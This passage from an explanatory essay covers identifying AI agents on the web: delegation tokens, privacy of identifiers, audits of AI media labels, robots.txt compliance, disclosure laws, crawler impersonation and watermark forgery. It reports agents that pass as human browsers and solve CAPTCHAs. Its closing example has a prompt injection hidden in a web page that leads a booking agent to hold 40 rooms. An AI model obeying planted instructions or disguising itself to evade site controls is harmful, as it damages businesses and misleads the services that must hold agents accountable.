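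The hotel could have used this token to refuse the third hold. But the start-up runs the server that issued it, so the hotel has only the start-up's word that the traveller exists and agreed to two rooms. OAuth works best when the service already has an account for the user and can ask that user directly. Otsuka and colleagues observe that when an agent uses another organisation's service, that service usually has no prior reason to trust whoever issued the agent's credentials.

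OAuth also assumes that the user is there at the start to give consent, but an agent may find at midnight that it needs a third room. A method called CIBA can send a consent request to the user's phone. This is reasonable for one extra room, but Otsuka and colleagues think it can't keep up with agents that act constantly.

The `act` field in the example refers to one run, but it could just as well refer to the booking product. The people who maintain OAuth are still discussing this distinction. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group used its autumn meetings to re-examine old assumptions, partly because agents now act with less human involvement. At IETF 127, it met with WIMSE, a group that works on identity for running software, to discuss whether OAuth's client identifier, which identifies the software asking for access,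 refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the community has "not always been terribly precise" about the difference.

The imprecision did little harm when the client was a calendar app, because a million copies of the app behaved in much the same way, but two runs of an agent may behave differently. If tokens identify only the product, the hotel can't stop a hijacked run without stopping every other run. But a product's identifier stays the same from day to day, and a service can use it to block a faulty release everywhere at once. An instance that lasts four minutes may be gone before anybody reacts, so its identifier would often be more useful for reading the logs afterwards than for blocking. A token can carry both identifiers, but that means keeping more records and more information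 about the user's activity.

### Subagents, shared agents and the user's own browser

Suppose the start-up's agent speeds up its search by creating 40 subagents, each of which holds one room. Security engineers have a rule, which Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation, that an agent must pass on the same permissions or fewer whenever it delegates. Permission to hold one room is narrower than the agent's own permission to hold two, so each delegation follows the rule even though the subagents together hold 40 rooms.

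To enforce the traveller's limit, the hotel has to know that all 40 tokens come from the same grant and count them together. The links between parent and child instances that Chan and colleagues propose would help. RFC 8693 also lets an issuer list earlier agents by nesting one `act` field inside another, but Darinor calls this "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a delegation chain trace it back to the original person. The links are also easily lost when a user pastes an old session's text into a new one, or combines two companies' agents in a program that neither company can see.

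Another problem arises when one agent serves thousands of customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions of people while websites see only an intermediary. If the hotel blocks `travel.example` because of one customer, it blocks all the others too. Cloudflare's response is the Hashed User ID, which, according to Rijo, lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. If each request carried such an ID, the hotel could see whether the 40 holds came from one account or 40, without learning anyone's name.

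This is probably the most useful identifier for the hotel's immediate problem. But the hotel would have to trust whoever assigns the IDs, and one person can open many accounts. The hotel could also punish the wrong party. If a bug in the start-up's software turned a request for one room into 40 holds, blocking the traveller's account would not stop the bug from affecting the next customer's agent. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's general principle is that sites should be able to recognise both the user and the agent's operator and hold each accountable.

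The situation reverses when the agent works inside the traveller's own browser. Its requests come from a home IP address and carry the traveller's cookies. If the traveller has an account at the hotel, the hotel knows who is visiting but not that software is doing the clicking. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect identifiers to be much weaker here because a browser session has no clean way to present an agent's identity. Cloudflare's proposals concentrate on agents hosted elsewhere and treat local ones separately.

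A browser maker could add a signed header to requests whenever an agent takes over. But the browser runs on the user's machine, and a user who wanted to pass as a human could choose a different one. The missing header may not matter much in a dispute over a bill, since the hotel can still pursue the customer. It matters more if the customer claims that the agent misunderstood, because the hotel would have no record that an agent was involved.

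### Linking a person's errands

A capable agent handles many of its user's affairs. In one week it might book a hotel, look for a heart specialist, compare rents and apply for jobs. If it shows the same identifier each time, the businesses it deals with can combine their records, or sell them to a company that combines them.

Flanagan argues that such records could reveal more than browsing history does. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone wants to fly, but an agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. No one in the transaction needs all of these details, yet engineers are designing credentials to communicate just such information about a user's intent and the limits of an agent's authority.

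Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to the cookies that websites already use to track people. A user can delete a cookie, but an identifier linked to a verified person is much harder to escape. A shared agent without user identifiers also gives its customers some privacy today, which identifiers could take away. Its requests reach websites from the operator's servers instead of the customer's home connection, much as with a VPN.

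Defenders want identifiers for the same reason that privacy advocates fear them, so better engineering can't simply remove the problem. In the hospital example, the warning about Agent85CTQ helps other insurers only if the agent shows them the same identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list such matching among the main benefits of agent IDs, but acknowledge that keeping detailed identity records may conflict with the GDPR, the European privacy law that requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold.

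A similar dispute has followed content provenance. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines how Content Credentials can record where a picture was taken and who made it, and how a related specification lets named people attach a verified identity to their work. Some creators want to be identified so that they get credit, while others want to stay anonymous. C2PA's designers intended creators to opt in, and they allow some sensitive details to be removed. But the companies that build C2PA into their products could override those choices, and removed information may still be accessible in some cases, according to C2PA's own analysis of possible harms, which also mentions enforced suppression of speech as a possible result.

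The World Privacy Forum also notes that missing metadata can count against a file, so a photographer who leaves out a name for safety may lose some of the viewer's trust. The pressure to disclose could be greater for agents. Chan and colleagues warn that users may have no real choice about accepting an ID if most services come to prefer agents that have one. A traveller's agent would also leave an identifier at every hotel it considered and rejected, whereas a photographer attaches a name to a picture that is meant for an audience.

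### What privacy costs in traceability

One answer is to give each site a different pseudonym for the same user. The start-up could take the traveller's account number and the hotel's domain, combine them with a secret key and hash the result. The hotel would see the same value whenever the traveller's agent returned, but a clinic would see an unrelated one. The secret key is essential because if the start-up hashed only the traveller's email address, anybody with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match.

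Per-site pseudonyms would deal with the 40 holds at one hotel. They would fail if the agent held one room at each of 40 hotels, because every hotel would see a new guest with a single reservation. Only the start-up could see the pattern, and it may have little reason to look. It would still have the complete list of the traveller's errands.

Operators could instead disclose users' names only on legal process, such as a warrant or a court order. Chan and colleagues suggest that some information may be appropriate only for government authorities, and in their scam-call scenario the police may need a warrant to see the operators' logs. This suits serious crimes, but the hotel's owner could easily spend more on a lawyer than the lost bookings were worth, and the start-up might delete its records before a court ruled. It also doesn't remove the danger to users, since hackers could steal the operator's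 database and a repressive government could make laws that let it demand the names.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger protection. They let an agent prove a statement, such as "a verified customer authorised this booking", without revealing which customer. Otsuka and colleagues note that the proofs can also prevent services from linking separate uses of the same credential. But then the hotel couldn't tell whether one customer or 40 had authorised the holds, unless the system also limited how often each customer could use the credential. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe the technology as available but complex and not yet widely used.

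Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, describes a "rate limit trilemma" in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. An operator could protect its users by giving the agent a new identifier for every task. Attackers may also change identifiers, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn, and a website would have trouble telling the two apart.

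The standards community has not settled on an arrangement. The agenda for a session on tracing agents' actions at IETF 127 included privacy, and the IETF allowed no presentations of draft solutions.

Some services can avoid the choice. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and that for some purposes it may not need to identify the agent. The hotel could ask for a refundable deposit on every hold. That would put off a few honest guests, but it would make 40 holds expensive for anyone and would not require a new identifier.

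## Why labels go missing, and what a missing label means

An identifier can't help the hotel unless agents present it, and most companies that run agents can still choose whether theirs do. Media companies have faced a similar choice for longer. Several promised to label AI-made pictures and videos, and outsiders have since checked how often the labels appear.

### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested the labels by putting up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. According to its audit, published in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, but labelled only 55% of the AI images. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with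 its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, partly because Google had begun to attach metadata more consistently.

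The March audit was a fairly easy test, because its content came from three large companies that had pledged in 2023 to mark it, and all five platforms had promised to label such material. The labeling rate for all AI content online is probably lower, since some generators add no marks and some people remove them.

### Where the labels get lost

A label appears only if the generator attaches metadata, the metadata survives the upload, and the platform reads it and shows a label. Failures occur at each step.

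Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that it did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, Meta records that AI made a picture in an older photo-metadata field. OpenAI and Google record it in a Content Credential, but they use different versions of the C2PA standard. The platforms, in turn, read different formats:

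| Platform | OpenAI's content | Google's content | Meta's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Labelled some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one generator out of three, which probably explains why both scored 67%.

Uploading a file can also destroy the record. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* gives the example of a picture that loses its Content Credential when someone sends it as a Facebook message and downloads it again. Platforms re-encode the pictures they receive, and keeping the credential would add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. Indicator also found that the result could depend on which device it used to upload.

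Even when the metadata reaches a platform, users may not see it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform may also fail to label some copies of a recording it has already decided is fake. In June 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company for not automatically labelling every copy of the same manipulated media, calling this "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Euronews (2025).

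Small failures add up quickly along such a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generators attach metadata to 90% of AI pictures, that 80% of those pictures keep it through the upload, and that platforms show a label on 70% of the pictures that still have it. The share of AI pictures with a label is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about half, although no step works less than 70% of the time. If the generators became perfect, the share would rise only to 56%. If the platforms labelled everything they could, it would rise to 72%, and the remaining gap would be out of their hands. A company that improves its own step therefore can't promise viewers a reliable label.

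Real failures are less evenly spread than in this calculation. LinkedIn labelled everything from two generators and nothing from the third, so one software change could raise its score from 67% to nearly 100%. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats, which would also close much of the gap. These fixes are easy enough that the main obstacle is probably motivation. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that the results suggest disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

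### How often agents identify themselves

Nobody has run an equivalent audit of agents by sending hundreds of them to websites and counting how many disclose that they are AI. The closest thing is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that most products had no documented practice of disclosing AI by default. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index therefore shows only what companies had told the public by the end of 2025.

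Some of the gaps are deliberate. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers, who may not know about it or want it. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that the rules for crawlers should not apply to its assistant because it does what a human assistant would do. Amazon has challenged that view in court.

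There is better evidence on the related question of whether bots follow voluntary rules. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists, for each named bot, which pages it may visit and how fast. Nothing technical enforces these rules, so they work only if the bot opens the file, looks for its own name and obeys.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 bots that gave their names when they visited Duke University's websites. On one busy site, the researchers changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. They started with the usual version, which allowed nearly everything. They then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, next limited most bots to a single part of the site, and finally told most bots to stay out altogether. At the university's request, they exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines, from the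 last two restrictions.

The researchers then calculated what share of the bots' activity followed each rule:

| Rule | Average, all bots | ChatGPT-User | Headless browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds | 62% | 91% | 4% |
| Visit one part of the site only | 31% | 13% | 28% |
| Stay out | 26% | 100% | 1% |

ChatGPT-User is OpenAI's bot for fetching a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Headless browsers run without a visible window and are popular with people who copy data from websites. On average, bots complied less with the more burdensome rules. The 62% figure for the 30-second delay overstates compliance, because many bots already waited that long before the rule was introduced, and a bot that made only one request was counted as compliant. In the tests of the two bans, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file containing the rules.

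These results come from one university site in early 2025. Impostors using the names of well-known bots may have lowered some scores, though Kim and colleagues found few suspicious visits for most bots. More importantly, the averages include only software that identified itself, so a bot posing as an ordinary Chrome user could ignore every rule without affecting them.

ChatGPT-User's perfect score under the full ban may also be out of date. PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the language about robots.txt compliance from its documentation for this bot. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user starts each visit. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all its bots respect it.

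TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing, reported that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had told them to avoid. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, and it counts every request to a forbidden page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey. But the figures fit with OpenAI's change of policy, and they show that a promise gives a website little protection when a company can withdraw it by editing a web page.

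Signing is patchy, like media labeling, even at a company that supports it. Google (2026) introduced a user-agent string called Google-Agent in March and published instructions for checking its signatures in May. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, some of its agents do not sign their requests, and the others sign only some of theirs. Google explains that websites have spent decades building systems around addresses and user-agent strings, and that changing these systems takes time. A hotel that rejected every unsigned request with the Google-Agent string would turn away some genuine ones.

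### Will agents do any better than media companies?

Companies may adopt agent identification more widely than they adopted media labels, mainly because a website can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent.

A viewer who wants a label on a picture can't make Instagram show one, and Instagram loses little by leaving it off. The hotel is in a stronger position because it both suffers from the 40 holds and decides whether to accept them. If it refuses unsigned holds, or asks for a deposit with each one, the travel start-up has an immediate reason to sign. The signature also has a shorter path than a picture's metadata, since it only goes from the start-up to the hotel's proxy.

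Payment networks could apply much more pressure, because few merchants can do without them. A card network could require a signed credential for every purchase by an agent, or it could make the credential optional but have the merchant pay for any fraud committed without one. Card networks used the second method to spread chip cards in the United States. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally had to pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a reader would have prevented. A payment rule would not help with the 40 holds, however, because the hotel doesn't charge for them.

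The hotel also wants guests. If it turns away an unsigned agent, the agent can book a room elsewhere, and the start-up may never notice losing access to one small hotel. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Crawlers are not booking agents, but a hotel owner could reasonably worry about a similar loss. A large booking platform has more leverage, as does a company like Cloudflare that sets defaults for many sites at once.

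Those defaults can also discourage operators from identifying their agents. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, domains new to its service would block agents by default on pages with advertisements. It reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. The rule covers bots that openly identify themselves, including ChatGPT-User, but an agent that passes for a person using Chrome may still get in. Cloudflare also blocks unverified bots by default, so the disguise works only if Cloudflare doesn't detect it. How much an operator gains by identifying its agent therefore depends partly on how well websites detect agents that don't identify themselves.

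Agents that work in the user's own browser are the hardest case. Their requests look like the user's, and people's browsers don't sign requests with Web Bot Auth. If the hotel refused every unsigned request, it would turn away nearly all its human guests.

Adoption will probably be uneven. Services that already make visitors log in or pay can require credentials with little extra trouble, and operators that host many agents have a reputation to protect, so the comparison with media labels is too pessimistic for both groups. It may be about right for ordinary browsing and for agents that run on people's own computers.

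### What a missing mark tells you

Until adoption is nearly complete, websites and viewers have to decide how to interpret a missing mark. When Goedecke wrote about this problem for photographs, shortly before the European labelling rules took effect, the Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photos by default. FotoForensics, a site that analyses pictures, was receiving about 900,000 pictures a year, but only about a dozen a week were signed, and nearly all of those were AI-made, so it was normal for a photo to be unsigned.

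When few cameras sign their photos, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 80 of every 100 pictures are real photos and 20 are fakes whose makers never attach a camera's signature. If cameras sign 10% of the real photos, 72 real photos and 20 fakes are unsigned. An unsigned picture then has a 22% chance of being fake (20 out of 92), barely more than the 20% for pictures in general.

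More generally, if a share *h* of honest items carry a mark and dishonest items never do, a missing mark multiplies the odds that an item is dishonest by 1/(1 − *h*).

| Real photos with a signature | A missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes only when nearly all real photos are signed. Even when cameras sign 90% of them, 8 of the 28 unsigned pictures are genuine. Anyone who treated all 28 as fakes would wrong many photographers, some of whom may have removed their signatures for safety.

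A missing AI label, by contrast, makes a picture slightly more likely to be real. If platforms labelled half of the AI pictures in the example, 10 of the 90 unlabelled pictures would be AI-made, or 11%. But someone who wants to deceive can remove the metadata or choose a generator that adds none, so a missing label is very weak evidence about the pictures that matter most. Patchy labelling may even do harm if viewers take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. IPTC quotes the social scientist Maurice Jakesch, who warned that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

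Agents pose an additional difficulty because human visitors don't sign either. Suppose the hotel's website gets 800 visits from people in a month, 150 from well-behaved agents and 50 from agents that cause trouble. If all the well-behaved agents sign and no one else does, 50 of the 850 unsigned visits are trouble, or about 6%, compared with 5% of all visits before anyone signed. Cameras could in principle sign every honest photograph, but even if every honest agent signed, most honest visits to the hotel would still be unsigned because they come from people.

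A missing signature is much more useful if the hotel already knows that the visitor is software. In the same example, agents make 200 visits, and the 50 without a signature are exactly the troublesome ones. Real traffic would be messier, because it includes harmless old scripts that nobody has updated, and because a troublemaker can also register a domain and sign its requests. Still, signatures work best combined with software detection, since a website that can't tell agents from people learns little from a missing signature.

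The hotel doesn't have to decide whether an unsigned visitor is honest, though. It could let anybody read its prices, allow known signers two free holds, and ask everybody else for a deposit. An unofficial guide, specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, recommends a gentler policy, under which unsigned requests are treated as they are today and signed ones can earn more trust. That protects ordinary guests but gives an operator less reason to start signing.

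### Which missing labels are now illegal

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places its main duties on the provider, the company that offers an AI system under its own name. The provider must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

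The marking duty applies to the generator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that platforms that only pass on other people's content have no such duty under the Act, but the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks. With the invented rates above, if all generators complied fully, the share of labelled pictures would rise from 50% to 56%.

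California's law covers more of the chain. Since 2 August, AI services with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). In August, Indicator reported finding detectors for only six of thirteen companies.

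Under the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard from 1 January 2027, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply generators that omit the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Rules for makers of cameras and other recording devices follow in 2028, and could eventually make a missing signature on a photo more informative. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. It also describes a pending bill, SB 1000, that would rewrite parts of the act.

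The California duties concern images, video and audio, so they don't cover an agent's email or its request to hold a room. The European guidelines deal with agents directly. An agent that can interact with people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict when its agent will interact with people must design it to disclose itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. A hidden watermark is not enough, because the person has to be able to notice the disclosure.

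The Commission also wants agents to prove their identity where feasible, and suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold the credentials. But the guidelines are not binding. Their summary of Article 50 mentions only a duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI, so a court might not agree that the agent must also name its user. Naming the user would also defeat the purpose of the pseudonyms that could protect a traveller's privacy.

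The guidelines largely exempt communication between machines. Providers don't have to mark a web request or a browser action, because nobody is meant to read it. The same goes for messages between agents that no person sees. The duty to inform people also excludes background calls between AI systems when the output isn't meant for a person.

In the hotel case, the start-up would be the provider because it offers the agent under its own name. If the agent emailed the receptionist about a late arrival, the email would have to disclose that an AI had written it on the traveller's behalf, and its text would need a machine-readable mark. The 40 holds, which went to a web server, need no mark. The start-up probably had no duty to tell the hotel that an agent was making them, unless a court decided that the agent was interacting with the staff who saw the bookings.

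## Who gains from a false identity

The hotel learns little from a request without a name, but a false name can be worse because it sends the owner after the wrong party. Spoofing means presenting a false identity, such as another company's agent or a human visitor. Stripping the AI label from a picture isn't spoofing, because it removes one identity without supplying another. A thief who steals the start-up's private key can pose as the start-up with genuine signatures, so the start-up has to withdraw the key. In a hijacking, the start-up's own agent sends the request under its own name, but an outsider has changed the agent's goal.

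### The camera that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials. About a week later Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a photo from another camera that had no certificate. He later got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

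The camera used its own genuine key to sign a picture that had come from somewhere else, so Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those used by photographers who had done nothing wrong. It told users that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

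The revocation had less effect than Nikon wanted. A camera that didn't connect to Nikon's cloud service kept its certificate and could go on signing. Validation tools also continued to accept the pug image unless the user turned on the revocation check, which was off by default. Nikon couldn't change that default because other people maintain the tools. In August 2026 Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

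Camera makers can also check whether the scene is real. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a test of whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a picture on a screen. This addresses a simpler trick than Horshack's, in which the image of the pug never passed in front of the lens. The test might still accept a photo of the hotel owner's poster of the Mediterranean.

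### Watermarks copied onto other pictures

Anyone with a watermarked picture has a sample of the watermark. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to forge a watermark from one such picture, without access to the watermarking software or its detector. The researchers trained a model to recognise unnatural patterns in images, used it to estimate the watermark, and added the estimate to an unrelated picture. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another method, which uses off-the-shelf image generators and also works on real-world photographs.

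A forger could use these methods to make a genuine photo look AI-generated, or to blame a company for something its model never made. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an open model to produce content that denies historical events, then adds another provider's watermark. As a defence, the paper proposes that the provider choose at random among several secret keys. A genuine item should match exactly one key, so a match with two or more is evidence of forgery.

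Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tie the watermark to what the picture shows. Their generator hides a short coded summary of the picture alongside the watermark. If a forger moves both to a different picture, the summary no longer fits, and the detector reports a forgery. In one of their tests, an earlier defence accepted up to 55% of watermarks copied onto existing images, while the new one accepted none. For new images generated from a stolen watermark, the earlier defence accepted at most 46.2% and the new one at most 1.8%.

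Those results assume that the forger can't submit pictures to the detector and learn from the answers. That may be hard to guarantee in California, where large AI services must now offer the public a free detection tool.

### Real footage that people call fake

The existence of convincing fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Poynter, a journalism institute, reports that politicians and even police have learned to dismiss photos and videos as fake.

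*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who did this kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, according to EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. This was true even among voters from other parties. The lie worked mostly against written reports, and was less convincing to participants who had seen a video.

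Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a clearer effect with video. They showed 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two US politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The average ratings for the two politicians were 4.39 and 4.07 after the false deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

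The experiment may overstate the benefit of lying because it compared the lie with an apology, a weak alternative that confirms the politician was drunk. Schiff and colleagues instead compared lying about a video with silence. Doubts about the video also explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings between the lie and the apology (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may have come from not admitting to anything.

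### Who gains online

Agents and other automated visitors offer more ways to profit from a false appearance:

| False appearance | Who gains | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| An agent poses as a human | The operator and its user | Access to sites that block bots |
| A scraper poses as a well-known crawler | Whoever runs the scraper | The access that sites give the real crawler |
| An attacker uses the name of a rival's agent | The attacker | The rival gets the complaints and may lose access |
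| A person says "my agent did it" | The person | Less blame for a deliberate act |
| An operator denies that an agent was its own | The operator | Complaints and bills go elsewhere |

An agent that poses as a human avoids the growing restrictions on openly identified bots. PPC Land reports that more than 35% of major websites now tell OpenAI's GPTBot not to access them, seven times the share in August 2023. It suggests that AI companies disguise their agents so they can still fetch the pages their users ask for.

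TollBit (2025) reports that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet look just like people in a site's logs. They send Chrome's user-agent string, load pages and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Not all of this is strictly spoofing. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, so its string describes the browser fairly accurately, but it still misleads the website by leaving out the agent.

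The excuse "my agent did it" is the closest counterpart to the liar's dividend. A traveller who deliberately held 40 rooms could tell the hotel that the agent had misunderstood. The excuse is believable because agents do misunderstand, just as a false claim that a video is a deepfake is believable because deepfakes exist. But a politician who calls a video fake denies that the event happened, while the traveller admits that it happened and that the agent was theirs. The hotel at least knows whom to argue with, however a court would treat the excuse. The experiments on politicians don't show how a hotel owner who had lost a Saturday's business would respond to the excuse.

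An operator can even deny any connection with the agent. PPC Land describes a broadly similar dispute in Reddit's complaint against Anthropic. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had kept its crawler off Reddit since mid-May, but Reddit said its logs showed more than 100,000 later visits by ClaudeBot and other Anthropic bots. If a log records only a bot's name, the operator can reply that somebody else used the name. This is often true, so the reply is credible even when it is false. A matching network address or a valid signature makes that reply much less credible.

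### How often impostors use crawlers' names

The best measurements are of crawlers, whose names appear in millions of server logs. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet scanning, found that requests sent between 28 July and 23 August 2026 from the same 824 addresses used the names of six AI crawlers belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The senders were looking for files that contain passwords and cloud access keys. Their ClaudeBot user-agent string was identical to Anthropic's, so a rule that checked only the string couldn't tell them from the real crawler.

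None of the 824 addresses appeared in the ranges that the four companies publish for their crawlers, so a website that checked each visitor's address against those ranges would have caught every impostor. GreyNoise saw only the requests, so it doesn't know whether anyone obtained a password. The episode could still have harmed the real crawlers if administrators noticed the attempted thefts and blocked ClaudeBot by name.

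HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, studied two weeks of requests to its customers' websites made under the names of 16 AI crawlers. It estimated that 5.7% of these requests were fake, or more than 2 million a day. The share can be much higher for particular names. GreyNoise recorded 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, all of them fake, because no Google crawler uses that name. Publishers only use it in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training.

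Duane Forrester, who writes about search engines, checked the logs of a single website and found that impersonators used the most trusted crawler name most often. According to Search Engine Journal, his check labeled a visit "unverifiable" rather than fake when an address list failed to load or a record was missing.

Googlebot's popularity with impostors fits the idea that people fake the identities that bring the most access. Websites have a strong reason to let Google's crawler in because they want to appear in its search results. But impostors may also choose Googlebot because it is one of the oldest and best-known names. Some used strings from products that Google had retired years earlier, which suggests they copied an old list without much thought. Data from one website can't distinguish between these explanations.

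DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, sent requests under the false name ChatGPT-User to 698,214 websites and reported that 80% were not protected against the impersonation. That figure probably overstates the danger, because a site that lets anybody read its public pages loses nothing by admitting an impostor. The false name matters when it gets the visitor something an unnamed visitor would not get, such as a higher request limit.

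### Why an agent's credential is worth more than a label

An impostor has a financial reason to fake an identity when

chance of success × value of the access > cost of the attempt.

Copying a user-agent string takes almost no effort, so even a small privilege makes it worthwhile. This may be why impostors bother with a name as useless as Google-Extended. Signatures make impersonation harder, because an impostor has to steal a key or fool the software that holds it. But as services give more valuable privileges to signed identities, some attackers will find that worth the effort too.

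A label that identifies a picture as AI-made is mostly a warning. Few people want one on their own work, so the usual attack is to remove it. Forging the label mainly helps someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo or embarrass a model's owner. A camera's Content Credential is more attractive to forge because it gives viewers a reason to believe the picture.

An agent's credential can let its holder skip a CAPTCHA, reserve a room or spend money, and a server usually grants the access in a fraction of a second, without anybody looking at the request. Viewers who learn a week later that a picture's credential was false can change their minds about the picture, although some harm may already have occurred. But if an agent reserves a hotel's Saturday rooms with a false credential and the hotel finds out on Sunday, it can no longer sell them.

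Anyone promoting agent credentials faces a dilemma, because these privileges are both the main reason for honest operators to sign their requests and the reason dishonest ones want the same identity. Operators have little reason to sign if the hotel gives signed agents nothing extra. But if the hotel lets the start-up hold any number of rooms without a deposit, the start-up's key becomes useful to anyone who wants to keep those rooms empty.

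The hotel can at least limit how much an impostor can gain from each identity. If known signers get two free holds, an impostor who steals the start-up's key gets only two. This is also a reason to grant specific privileges instead of treating a known name as safe for everything. An agent that is allowed to hold a room doesn't need permission to change other guests' bookings.

### A valid signature on a hijacked agent's request

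Signatures stop an impostor who uses the start-up's name but doesn't have its key, but they don't help when the start-up's own agent sends the request on an outsider's instructions.

Suppose a competing hotel across the road hides an instruction in a web page about local accommodation, telling booking agents to hold every room they can at the first hotel. The start-up's agent reads the page while looking for a cheap room, follows the instruction and signs 40 holds. The signatures pass the first hotel's checks because the start-up's agent really did sign the requests with its own key. The competitor gets the guests whom the receptionist turns away, and the complaint goes to the start-up even though the competitor never faked its agent's name.

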